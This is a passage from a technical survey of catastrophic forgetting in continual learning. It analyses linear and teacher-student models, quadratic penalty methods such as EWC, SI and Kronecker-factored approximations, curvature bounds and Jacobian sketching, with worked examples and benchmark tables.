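Each task has 100 noiseless examples and the teachers have length 1, so an untrained model has an error of 1. The table shows the error on the first task.

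| | After task 1 | After task 2, perpendicular teacher | After task 2, same teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 weights | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 weights | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.81 |

With perpendicular teachers, the larger model forgets much less (0.11 compared with 0.75), but it also learned much less to begin with. Over a long sequence of mutually perpendicular teachers, the error on the first task levels off at 2, twice the error of an untrained model. If all the tasks share a teacher, the error shrinks by a constant factor with each task, which is much faster than the worst-case $1/k$ rate.

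Noise matters most near the interpolation threshold, where the model has barely enough weights to fit its examples. With $\sigma^2=0.1$, each fit adds 0.1 to the error at 200 weights but 1.1 at 110. The formula also gives later teachers more influence, so a task unlike the others does less harm if it comes early. Lin and colleagues found that some of their conclusions also hold for deep networks trained on real data.

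*Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues, 2021) separates similarity of inputs from similarity of teachers. A linear student learns from two linear teachers in turn, in the limit of infinitely many weights. Each task's inputs vary along only some of the coordinate axes, so each task uses only some of the weights. Training on the second task overwrites the first task's weights only where the two tasks share them. In a simple version, both tasks use the same number of weights with equal input variance. If they share a fraction $s$ of these weights and their teachers have correlation $\rho$, the first task's final error is $2s(1-\rho)$ times that of an untrained model. Sharing half the weights with an unrelated teacher therefore returns the error to its untrained level, while a correlation of 0.9 leaves it at a tenth of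 that level. During training on the second task, the first task's error can rise above its final value before coming back down.

If the teachers are identical, this model forgets nothing, but only because its inputs are aligned with the axes. This alignment makes every principal angle either 0° or 90°, which is Evron and colleagues' condition for no forgetting.

A network can forget even when its target stays the same. In *Learning curves for continual learning in neural networks*, Karakida and Akaho calculate typical errors for networks in the lazy regime. Learning one task helps with the next only if the similarity between their targets exceeds a critical value, yet learning the next task causes catastrophic forgetting of the first even when the targets are very similar. They also train the network on the same target twice, using separate samples. The second sample reduces the error on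 new data if it is the same size as the first, but it can raise the error if the sizes differ, which they call self-knowledge forgetting. They observed both effects in deep networks too.

Training a linear model on more data about the same target can increase its expected error. Suppose the model has two weights, with target values $(1,1)$, and the two input coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.25. Earlier training has left the weights at $(1,0)$, so the expected squared error is 0.25. The new sample is a single example with input $(1,0.5)$ and label 1.5, for which the model predicts 1. The smallest weight change that fits this example is $(0.4,0.2)$, which mostly affects the weight that was already right. The new weights, $(1.4,0.2)$, are closer to the target than the old ones, as the projection argument guarantees, but the expected squared error has risen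 to 0.32. Fitting a second example as well, with input $(1,-0.5)$, would have given the correct value for both weights.

*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect of task similarity on forgetting depends on how many spare weights the model has. The second task is a random orthogonal transformation of the first, an idealised version of permuting an image's pixels. In highly overparameterised models, an intermediate amount of change causes the most forgetting. The same pattern appears when a single input of length 1 turns by an angle $a$ and keeps its label $y$. The squared drift is then $y^2\cos^2a\,(1-\cos a)^2$, which is zero at 0° and 90° and peaks between them at 60°.

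Near the interpolation threshold, forgetting instead rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. With as many independent examples as weights, each task has only one solution, so training on the new task completely replaces the old solution. A bigger transformation moves the new solution further from the old one. The two tasks then generally have no common solution, so the rates for shared solutions do not apply. Goldfarb and colleagues' experiments with neural networks on permutation benchmarks support the predicted pattern.

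## Quadratic penalties as stand-ins for old losses

A uniform penalty on weight changes resists every direction equally, including directions that don't affect the old tasks. A better penalty would approximate the shape of the old loss, rising steeply only in directions that harm those tasks. The second-order Taylor expansion of the old loss provides such an approximation. In *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2021) treat EWC and several related methods as versions of this expansion that take less computation. They also bound how far training with the approximation can diverge from training on the real losses.

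### From a Taylor expansion to a penalty

Let $\hat w_1$ be the weights at the end of task 1. In the expansion of that task's loss around them, the constant term has no effect on training, and the gradient term is close to zero if training has converged. The quadratic term depends on the old weights and the Hessian $H_1$ but not on the old data, so a learner can store it and minimise

$$L_2(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}(w-\hat w_1)^\top H_1(w-\hat w_1)$$

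while training on task 2. The expansion itself implies $\lambda=1$, but in practice researchers tune $\lambda$.

A third task adds a complication, because training on task 2 stops where the gradients of $L_2$ and the penalty cancel. The gradient of $L_2$ is generally not zero there, so leaving it out of the quadratic approximation introduces an error. Suppose a model has one weight and the first two losses are $\frac12w^2$ and $\frac12(w-1)^2$. Training on the first gives $w=0$, and penalised training on the second gives $w=0.5$. Separate penalties centred on these two points add up to $\frac12w^2+\frac12(w-0.5)^2$, which is smallest at $w=0.25$, while the sum of the true losses is smallest at $w=0.5$. Yin and colleagues use separate penalties of this kind in their experiments.

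*Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) uses a version of EWC that adds up the curvatures and centres a single penalty on the latest weights. In the example, this penalty is $(w-0.5)^2$, which differs from the sum of the true losses only by a constant. It works because the combined loss has zero gradient at the latest weights, even though the separate losses do not. Benzing credits this version to Ferenc Huszár and notes that it performs better.

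### Shortcuts to the Hessian

EWC replaces the Hessian with the diagonal of the Fisher information. For a classifier that gives label $y$ the probability $q(y)$, the loss on that label is $-\log q(y)$. Writing $g_y$ for the gradient of this loss, the Fisher information is

$$F=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y q(y)\,g_y\,g_y^\top\Big].$$

The curvature of the loss is its second derivative, $g_yg_y^\top-\nabla^2q(y)/q(y)$. Averaging over labels with probabilities $q(y)$ turns the first term into the Fisher information and the second into $-\sum_y\nabla^2q(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The Fisher information therefore equals the Hessian if the network's predicted probabilities are the true ones.

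The entries off the diagonal, which EWC discards, can matter a lot. Suppose two weights have the Hessian

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The move $(1,-1)$ raises the old loss by 0.1 and the move $(1,1)$ raises it by 1.9, but the diagonal approximation predicts a rise of 1 for both. Now suppose a new task requires the first weight to rise by 1 and doesn't depend on the second. The old loss rises least, by 0.095, if the second weight falls by 0.9 at the same time. A diagonal penalty leaves the second weight unchanged whatever the value of $\lambda$, so the old loss rises by 0.5, about five times as much.

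The Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs. The method separately averages the products of pairs of inputs and the products of pairs of error signals, and stores the two resulting matrices. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the full Hessian block has about 4.3 billion entries, while the two factors together have about 131,000.

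Synaptic Intelligence (SI), proposed in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), also uses a diagonal penalty. It scores each weight's importance by adding up its contribution to the fall in loss throughout training, whereas EWC computes the Fisher information once, at the end. At every step, SI multiplies each weight's gradient by the change in that weight. It then sums these products over the task, reverses the sign and divides by the squared distance the weight has moved (plus a small constant). If the loss is quadratic with curvature $h$, moving a weight a distance $D$ to the minimum lowers the loss by $\frac12hD^2$, so dividing by $D^2$ gives half the curvature.

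Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) scores a weight by how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in it. The score is the average absolute derivative, with respect to that weight, of the squared length of the predicted probability vector.

### What the importance scores measure

SI works for a different reason from the one its designers gave. Training computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, so the computed gradient is $g+\sigma$, where $g$ is the gradient on all the data and $\sigma$ is noise. With plain gradient steps of size 1, a weight's contribution to the fall in loss is $g(g+\sigma)$, which averages $g^2$. But SI uses the same batch for the gradient and the update, so it records $(g+\sigma)^2$, which averages $g^2$ plus the noise variance. Benzing measured this bias and found it five to six times as large as the rest of the score.

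The bias happens to be useful because it makes the SI score roughly proportional to the square root of the diagonal Fisher information $F$. The average squared gradient on small batches is roughly proportional to $F$, and Adam, the optimiser used in the experiments, divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The score is therefore roughly $F/\sqrt F=\sqrt F$. The MAS score is similar. For a confident classifier, it is close to the average absolute gradient $|g|$, which is proportional to the square root of the average of $g^2$ if the gradients are mostly normally distributed noise.

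To test this, Benzing compared the methods on ten Permuted MNIST tasks and on CIFAR-10 followed by five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Importance score | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| SI, bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| SI, bias removed | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
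| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

Removing the bias from SI's score made SI perform worse, but it did no worse when the score contained only the bias. If the explanation is right, SI should also perform worse with large batches, because they have less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, its accuracy on the CIFAR sequence fell to 70.0%, compared with 74.4% for a method that directly uses the square root of the squared gradients.

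If one weight has 100 times the Fisher information of another, EWC protects it 100 times as strongly, but SI and MAS protect it only about ten times as strongly, the square root of that ratio. The Taylor expansion gives no reason to take the square root. Since all the methods score about the same, these benchmarks evidently don't require accurate curvature values. But a uniform penalty reached only 88% on Permuted MNIST in Benzing's tests, so some information about importance did help.

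The tuned strength of EWC's penalty is another sign that the penalty doesn't closely approximate the old loss. The expansion multiplies $F_{ii}(w_i-\hat w_i)^2$ by $\frac12$, but the best multiplier in Benzing's search was 1,000 on Permuted MNIST and 50,000 on the CIFAR sequence.

A likely reason is that the classification loss becomes almost flat once a network is confident. Suppose a two-class network gives the right label a probability $p$ of 0.99. The curvature of the loss with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099. If later training lowers $p$ to 0.01, the loss rises by 4.6, but the quadratic term predicts a rise of only 0.42. If $p$ instead fell from 0.9999 to 0.0001, the loss would rise by 9.2, and the quadratic term would predict 0.017. Training longer on the old task therefore weakens the penalty while increasing the rise in loss that forgetting would cause.

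The same effect may explain why Fisher-based penalties prevent forgetting in linear regression but not in linear classification, as reported in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023). The regression loss is exactly quadratic, whereas a classification model that separates the classes can become more and more confident.

### Curvature times distance

The expansion also gives a simple estimate of forgetting without any penalty. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, assume that training on the first task ended at a minimum. If the second task then moves the weights by $\Delta w$, the rise in the first task's loss is

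$$L_1(\hat w_1+\Delta w)-L_1(\hat w_1)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H_1\,\Delta w\le\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta w\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, meaning the curvature in the sharpest direction. Flatter minima and shorter moves should both reduce forgetting.

The two sides are equal only if the whole move lies along the sharpest direction. For a move in a random direction, the expected rise in loss is half the average curvature times the squared distance, and in a large network the average curvature can be far below the maximum. But moves aren't random when the tasks' gradients overlap. *PLATE* (2026) bounds worst-case forgetting by the largest curvature among only the directions that a method allows. In the two-weight example above, allowing only multiples of $(1,-1)$ lowers the largest curvature from 1.9 to 0.1.

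Mirzadeh and colleagues used the estimate to choose settings for stable SGD. It combines dropout (randomly switching off units during training), small batches and a large initial learning rate, which should all lead to flatter minima. It also lowers the learning rate after every task, so the weights move less on later tasks. To separate the effects of curvature and distance, they trained on two Permuted MNIST tasks and used the stable settings for both, one or neither. The fifth column of the table is the right-hand side of the estimate, calculated from their measurements.

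| Task 1 settings | Task 2 settings | $\lambda_{\max}$ | $\|\Delta w\|$ | $\frac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta w\|^2$ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 2.19 | 73.1 | 5,850 | 1.61 |
| Stable | Ordinary | 2.21 | 174.4 | 33,600 | 4.77 |
| Ordinary | Stable | 7.72 | 74.7 | 21,500 | 12.45 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 7.73 | 178.4 | 123,000 | 19.37 |

The first task's settings changed the curvature, the second task's changed the distance, and both mattered. However, the estimate puts the two middle rows in the wrong order. It is also far too large as a prediction of loss, since guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. The weights must have moved mostly along flat directions, or well outside the region where the quadratic is accurate, or both.

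The stable settings were effective without a penalty. After 20 tasks with one pass through each task's data, average accuracy on Permuted MNIST was 80.1% with stable SGD, 70.7% with EWC and 44.4% with ordinary settings. On Split CIFAR-100, the figures were 59.9%, 42.7% and 40.4%. Part of the lead over EWC came from giving EWC ordinary settings. On Rotated MNIST, the stable settings raised EWC from 48.5% to 61.4%, though stable SGD with no penalty reached 70.8%. Those last two runs used different dropout and learning-rate decay, so comparing them doesn't show that the penalty itself did harm.

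*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the bound is vacuous if the weights can move arbitrarily far. The paper tests networks scaled so that they keep learning features as they get wider, and their weights move too far for the quadratic approximation to apply. Sharper minima were still associated with more forgetting. Curvature can therefore help predict forgetting even where this derivation doesn't explain the connection.

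### When a step on the copy lowers the real loss

With a penalty, training minimises an approximate loss $\tilde F$ in place of the real average loss $F$ over all $K$ tasks. Yin and colleagues bound the difference between the two gradients using three quantities:

- $\delta$ is the largest error in any stored Hessian, measured at the weights where the learner stored it.
- $d_k=\|w-\hat w_k\|$ is the distance from the current weights to those at the end of task $k$.
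- $\rho$ limits how fast the true Hessian can change as the weights move, and so limits the third derivatives of the loss.

The gradient of a quadratic is its Hessian times the distance moved, so an error of $\delta$ in the Hessian causes an error of up to $\delta d_k$ in the gradient. The true Hessian may also have changed by up to $\rho d_k$ along the way, which adds up to $\rho d_k^2$. Averaging over tasks gives

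$$\|\nabla\tilde F(w)-\nabla F(w)\|\le E(w)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(\delta d_k+\rho d_k^2\big).$$

Suppose the approximate gradient is at least $c$ times this possible error for some $c>1$, and the step size $\eta$ is at most $2(1-1/c)/\mu$, where $\mu$ is an upper limit on the curvature. A step on the approximate loss is then certain to lower the real one:

$$F(w_t)\le F(w_{t-1})-\eta\Big(1-\frac1c-\frac{\mu\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla\tilde F(w_{t-1})\|^2 .$$

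If the approximate gradient is smaller than the possible error, the real gradient may point the opposite way, and Yin and colleagues construct a one-weight example where it does. With one old task, one new task and $\delta=\rho=0.1$, the possible error is 0.1 at a distance of 1 and 0.6 at a distance of 3. As training continues, the approximate gradient usually shrinks and the distance usually grows, so the guarantee eventually stops applying. This is a reason to stop early or lower the learning rate.

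For $T$ steps of size $1/\mu$, they also prove that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\nabla F(w_{t-1})\|\le\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt T}+\beta+\gamma_1\sqrt T+\gamma_2T .$$

The first term is the usual benefit of training, and $\beta$ depends on how far apart the earlier tasks left the weights. The coefficients $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are proportional to $\delta$ and $\rho$, respectively. The last two terms grow because the proof allows the weights to travel a distance proportional to $\sqrt T$. In practice, weights that converge stop moving, so the bound can rise indefinitely while the real gradient stays small. The bound therefore shows a way that long training could do harm, but it doesn't imply that harm will occur.

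If the losses are convex, the growing terms disappear. The real loss then exceeds its minimum by at most $2\mu\tilde D^2/T$ plus a fixed error, where $\tilde D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum of the approximate loss. The fixed error contains $\delta$ times squared distances and $\rho$ times cubed distances. It vanishes if every loss is quadratic and the learner stores the full Hessians.

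For performance on new data, Yin and colleagues assume that the learner stores the exact Hessian of each old training loss, and derive the bound

$$F(w)\le\text{penalised training loss}+\text{sampling error}+\frac{\rho}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}d_k^3 .$$

More training data reduces the sampling error but not the cubic term, which grows quickly as $w$ moves away from zero. For example, if the old loss is $\frac12w^2+\frac16w^3$, then $\rho=1$ and the quadratic approximation around zero is $\frac12w^2$, which is off by 0.17 at $w=1$ and by 4.5 at $w=3$.

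The proof contains a mistake in the sampling error. It adds the errors in the estimated gradients and Hessians without multiplying them by $d_k$ and $\frac12d_k^2$, which is valid only if the weights move a distance of at most 1. With the factors restored, enough data still removes the sampling error, but more data is needed when the weights move farther.

### Better Hessians and longer training

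The experiments compared plain training, EWC, SI and the Kronecker method on 20 tasks each of Permuted MNIST, Rotated MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. The networks for the two MNIST benchmarks had two hidden layers of 256 units. On Split CIFAR-100, every task had its own head. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent. An epoch is one pass through a task's data.

| | Epochs per task | Plain training | EWC | SI | Kronecker | All tasks at once |
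|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 1 | 59.1 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 82.9 | 96.8 |
| Permuted MNIST | 32 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 78.2 | 96.0 | 96.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 1 | 41.9 | 47.7 | 42.1 | 69.1 | 97.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 32 | 46.6 | 62.4 | 58.3 | 81.9 | 97.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 1 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 29.9 | 31.6 | 62.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 32 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 59.9 | 62.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 128 | 30.9 | 37.0 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 62.6 |

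The Kronecker method performed best on every benchmark, and on Permuted MNIST it scored within a point of a network trained on all the tasks at once. It took five times as much computation as EWC on the digits and ten times as much on Split CIFAR-100.

These results fit the theory, but the Kronecker method's lead may be partly due to a weak EWC baseline. EWC reached 56.9% here and 97.1% in Benzing's experiments, which used half as many tasks, much wider networks (2,000 units per layer) and a far stronger penalty. Yin and colleagues chose $\lambda=1$ for EWC on Permuted MNIST, which would make their penalty 2,000 times weaker than Benzing's if both papers scale the Fisher information the same way. Hessian accuracy also can't easily explain SI's 21-point lead over EWC on Permuted MNIST, since both methods use a diagonal approximation. Yin and colleagues don't measure $\delta$ for any method,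 so their results can't show how much of each difference comes from Hessian accuracy.

The effect of training length varied. On Permuted MNIST, more epochs lowered accuracy under plain training and EWC but raised it under the Kronecker method. On Rotated MNIST, 32 epochs were better than one for every method. On Split CIFAR-100, accuracy rose and then fell with all four methods, and Yin and colleagues say that for plain training, EWC and SI this exactly matches their theorem. This claim is too strong, because an upper bound that falls and then rises is consistent with many other accuracy curves. Overfitting could also contribute to the decline, since each task has only 2,500 training images and the tables don't separate accuracy on new tasks from forgetting of old ones. Benzing reports that longer training usually helps methods of this kind, and raised SI's accuracy on Permuted MNIST from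 97.2% to 98% by training for 200 epochs instead of 20.

### Linear models, where the quadratic is exact

In a linear model with squared error, the third derivatives are zero, so any failure of the penalty must come from compressing the Hessian or from choosing the wrong strength. Heckel (2021), in *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, starts with no compression at all. If $J_A$ is the Jacobian of the first task, $y_A$ its labels and $\hat w_A$ the weights that fit it best, then

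$$\tfrac12\|J_Aw-y_A\|^2=\tfrac12\|J_A(w-\hat w_A)\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

The identity holds because the remaining errors at the best fit are perpendicular to any change in the outputs that the model can produce. The right-hand side is the quadratic penalty with Hessian $J_A^\top J_A$ and $\lambda=1$. Learning the tasks in sequence with this penalty therefore gives exactly the same model as training on all the data together.

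The exact penalty also handles noise correctly. Suppose a model has one weight, all inputs equal 1, and both tasks have the same true weight and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With 100 old examples and ten new ones, $J_A^\top J_A$ is 100. The penalised fit is then the average of all 110 labels, with variance $\sigma^2/110$, whereas plain training on the new task gives the average of only the ten new labels, with variance $\sigma^2/10$.

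A uniform penalty restricts movement equally in all directions, including those that barely affect the old loss. Suppose the old loss has curvatures of 1 and 0.01 along two separate weights, and the new loss has curvature 1 along both and reaches its minimum when each weight rises by 1. With a uniform penalty of $\lambda=1$, both weights move halfway, so the old loss rises by 0.126 and the new loss ends at 0.25. With the exact penalty, the first weight still moves halfway, but the second moves 99% of the way. The old loss then rises by 0.130, and the new loss ends at 0.125.

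*Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) studies the uniform penalty for two linear regression tasks. Forgetting can be catastrophic when the tasks are dissimilar. The penalty reduces forgetting but causes intransigence, the failure to learn the new task fully.

### Random sketches of the Jacobian

Like the gradients that OGD stores, $J_A$ usually takes more memory than the old data. Heckel compresses it by multiplying it by a random matrix $S$ with $s$ rows and independent normal entries of mean 0 and variance $1/s$. Each row of the result is a random combination of all the old gradients. The expected value of $S^\top S$ is the identity matrix, so the compressed penalty equals the full penalty on average, and its random error shrinks as $s$ grows.

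For two regression tasks with $d$ weights, $n$ examples each and normally distributed inputs, the distance from the learned weights to the best compromise is at most of order

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac dn}+\sqrt{\frac ds}\right)\big(\|w_A\|+\|w_B\|+\sigma\big),$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the tasks' true weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The term in $n$ comes from limited data and the term in $s$ from the sketch. A small error requires $s$ to be at least of order $d$, but a sketch with $d$ rows of $d$ numbers is as big as the Hessian itself, so here compression saves nothing. It pays off when the gradients mostly vary along a few directions. If the combined Jacobian of the two tasks has rank $r$, meaning that its rows span only $r$ dimensions, the error from the sketch is proportional to $\sqrt{r/s}$.

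Heckel extends the guarantee to infinitely wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime. The sketch adds a term to the bound on the error for new data. This term falls as $1/\sqrt s$ and grows as $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest singular value of the kernel matrix for both tasks' data, so the term can be large if some examples are nearly identical.

The experiments separate failures caused by the diagonal approximation from those caused by the quadratic approximation. In one experiment, a network with a shared head learned pairs of digits. Its first layer was random and fixed, so the model was linear in its trained weights, and with squared error this made the quadratic approximation exact. EWC failed, as it does in ordinary networks with a shared head, but a sketch with 100 rows did almost as well as training on all the data, so the diagonal approximation must have caused EWC's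 failure. On Permuted MNIST, the same kind of model needed 400 rows to come close to joint training, and the gap widened with each task as errors from successive sketches accumulated.

The sketches use a lot of memory. The larger network in these experiments had 397,510 weights, so a 100-row sketch stores about 40 million numbers per task, compared with about 47 million pixels in the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

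### Why a diagonal sometimes suffices

On ten Permuted MNIST tasks, the larger network performed almost as well with EWC as with joint training. Even a uniform penalty came within about two percentage points, after Heckel tuned its strength separately for each layer's weights and biases. This was much better than the 88% in Benzing's test.

To explain this success, Heckel analyses a simplified version of the benchmark. Task $T$ has two clusters of points, centred at $\mu_T$ and $-\mu_T$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Shuffling the pixels makes the centres of different tasks nearly perpendicular. A linear classifier trains with squared error on unlimited data. For centres of length 1, the Hessian of task $A$'s loss is proportional to $\sigma^2I+\mu_A\mu_A^\top$, and the best classifier for both tasks points along $\mu_A+\mu_B$.

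If every coordinate of $\mu_A$ has the same magnitude, the diagonal of this Hessian is constant, so EWC becomes a uniform penalty. The learned weights are then a combination of $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and strengthening the penalty shifts them from $\mu_B$ towards $\mu_A$. Some intermediate strength gives exactly the right direction, so EWC can find the best classifier without a good approximation of the Hessian. Heckel suggests that MNIST roughly meets this equal-magnitude condition because most pixels are close to fully black or fully white.

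This success depends on tuning $\lambda$. With 784 coordinates, $\sigma^2=0.1$ and perpendicular centres, setting $\lambda=1$, the value given by the Taylor expansion, produces a classifier that misclassifies 6.4% of old examples but only 0.3% of new ones, an average of 3.3%. Raising $\lambda$ to about 3.3 reduces the average to 1.3%, the lowest that any linear classifier can reach on both tasks. But finding this value by trial and error requires testing on the old task, which means keeping some of its data.

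In a second example, the centres point along $(1,-0.8,0.8)$ and $(-1,0.5,-0.8)$, and the clusters are very narrow. Heckel shows numerically that EWC's average error is at least one and a half times the lowest possible, whatever the value of $\lambda$, and gives a similar example for the uniform penalty. The EWC example is extreme because the cosine of the angle between the centres is about $-0.98$, so the second task almost reverses the labels of the first. The centres are not exact opposites, and a classifier that handles both tasks has to rely on that small difference. This requires coordinated changes to several weights, which a diagonal penalty cannot favour.

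## Two teachers and one student

Projections and quadratic penalties both rely on old gradients or curvature, which become outdated if the network keeps learning new features. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* instead studies a network small enough to track exactly as its features change. Lee, Goldt and Saxe wanted to explain why forgetting is often worst when a new task is partly similar to the old one.

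### Partly similar image tasks

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reported this pattern in three standard image networks. In the basic experiment, each network learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, with a separate head for each task. Learning the second task reduced accuracy on the first from 77.1% to 59.2% in ResNet, from 79.7% to 58.8% in VGG and from 86.9% to 47.5% in DenseNet. Widening the networks hardly changed the percentage loss in accuracy, even over a roughly tenfold range in the number of weights.

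Most of the damage was in the layers nearest the output. Freezing the lowest layers after the first task had little effect on learning the second. Resetting the highest layers to their old values after the second task restored much of the lost accuracy on the first, and resetting the lowest layers helped less. Much of the old information survived in the network, as shown by a new linear classifier that read the internal activations and brought ResNet back to 75.9% accuracy, compared with 42.0% on the activations of an untrained ResNet.

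The effect of similarity on forgetting was confusing at first. The table shows Ramasesh and colleagues' results for a ResNet that learned ten ImageNet classes (animals, artefacts or a mixture) and then ten new ones. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy on the old classes, in percentage points.

| First task | Second task | Old animals | Old artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Animals | 8.9 | – |
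| Animals | Artefacts | 18.3 | – |
| Artefacts | Artefacts | – | 28.8 |
| Artefacts | Animals | – | 37.2 |
| Both | Animals | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Both | Artefacts | 20.6 | 23.3 |

When the first task contained only one kind of object, a similar second task caused less forgetting. When it contained both kinds, the classes similar to the second task were forgotten slightly more. The differences in the last two rows are only two or three points, about the size of the stated uncertainties, so ImageNet alone is weak evidence for this reversal. It also appeared on CIFAR-10 in all three types of network, except that VGG's truck class followed the pattern of the animal classes.

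In Ramasesh and colleagues' explanation, similarity depends on the network's features as well as on the images. A network trained only on ships and trucks has not been trained to represent animals differently from vehicles, so its features for any second task are fairly similar to those for the first. Training on animals and vehicles together separates their features. To measure similarity, they take the inner product of the last-layer features for each pair of old and new examples, sum the squares, and divide by the geometric mean of the same sums computed within each task.

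They also analyse a model that freezes the features after the first task and trains only the layer above them. This is a kernel model, so forgetting is low both when the old and new features are perpendicular and when the tasks are identical. But their theorem gives only an upper bound on forgetting and doesn't locate a peak between these extremes.

Ramasesh and colleagues looked for a peak in forgetting directly by building second tasks from weighted averages of old and new images and their labels. Forgetting was worst when the mixtures contained only 10–20% old data (according to the caption of their results, though their formula labels the mixtures the other way round). Lee and colleagues also found a peak, in a network with only eight hidden units, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Their worst mixture was about half old and half new, so the peak isn't always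 in the same place.

### Eleven numbers in place of 20,000 weights

In Lee and colleagues' model, an input $x$ has $D$ independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn from a normal distribution. Their equations allow several hidden units per teacher, but their main experiment uses one. Teacher $t$ then produces the label

$$y^{(t)}=v^{(t)}g(\rho_t),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{u_t\cdot x}{\sqrt D},$$

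where $v^{(t)}$ is $1$ or $-1$ and $g(z)=\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, an S-shaped function that rises from $-1$ to $1$. The student has two hidden units, enough to copy both teachers:

$$\hat y^{(t)}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}h_k^{(t)}g(\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt D}.$$

Both tasks use the input-to-hidden weights $w_k$, but each has its own head $h^{(t)}$. Training on the second task leaves the first head unchanged, so all forgetting comes from changes in the $w_k$. The teachers' weight vectors have squared length $D$, and their overlap,

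$$V=\frac{u_1\cdot u_2}{D},$$

is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for perpendicular teachers and 1 for teachers with identical features.

The student's error on task 1 is half the expected squared difference between $\hat y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(1)}$. The input affects this difference only through $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\rho_1$. These are weighted sums of the same normal variables, so their joint distribution is also normal, and their variances and covariances determine it completely. Those variances and covariances are overlaps between weight vectors:

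$$Q_{kl}=\frac{w_k\cdot w_l}{D},\qquad R_k=\frac{w_k\cdot u_1}{D},\qquad U_k=\frac{w_k\cdot u_2}{D}.$$

Given the head weights, $Q$ and $R$ determine the error on task 1, and $Q$ and $U$ determine the error on task 2. The overlaps and head weights are the order parameters, a few numbers that are enough to calculate the error of a very large system. Here there are seven overlaps and four head weights. With $D=10{,}000$, the overlaps replace 20,000 input-to-hidden weights. Two students with the same order parameters have the same errors, even if their input-to-hidden weights differ.

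For this activation the averages have an exact formula. If $a$ and $b$ are normal variables with mean zero, variances $c_{aa}$ and $c_{bb}$ and covariance $c_{ab}$, then

$$\mathbb E[g(a)g(b)]=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{c_{ab}}{\sqrt{(1+c_{aa})(1+c_{bb})}}.$$

(The paper's appendix omits the factor of 2 here. Its formula for the error also adds the term combining student and teacher, which it should subtract.)

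Suppose one student unit has copied the first teacher perfectly and the other contributes nothing. If training on task 2 turns the first unit into a copy of the second teacher's unit, the error on task 1 rises from zero to

$$\frac13-\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac V2 .$$

This is 0.33 for perpendicular teachers, 0.17 at $V=0.5$ and zero at $V=1$. If the student always overwrote its old unit completely, forgetting would therefore fall steadily as the teachers became more similar. Forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity only if the amount of overwriting also varies with $V$. That amount depends on which hidden units the student re-uses for the second task.

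### How the overlaps change during training

At each step, the student receives an example it has never had before. Let $e=\hat y^{(1)}-y^{(1)}$ be its error on that example and $\eta$ the learning rate. During the first task, gradient descent changes $w_k$ by

$$-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt D}\,h_k^{(1)}\,g'(\lambda_k)\,e\,x .$$

Taking the inner product with $u_1/D$ turns $x$ into $\rho_1$ and gives the change in the student's overlap with the first teacher:

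$$R_k^{\text{new}}-R_k=-\frac{\eta}{D}\,h_k^{(1)}\,g'(\lambda_k)\,e\,\rho_1 .$$

The change depends on a random example, but it is only of order $1/D$. It takes about $D$ steps to change the overlap noticeably, and over that many steps most of the randomness averages out. If $\tau$ is the number of steps divided by $D$, then as $D$ grows the overlap follows a smooth curve:

$$\frac{dR_k}{d\tau}=-\eta\,h_k^{(1)}\,\mathbb E\big[g'(\lambda_k)\,e\,\rho_1\big].$$

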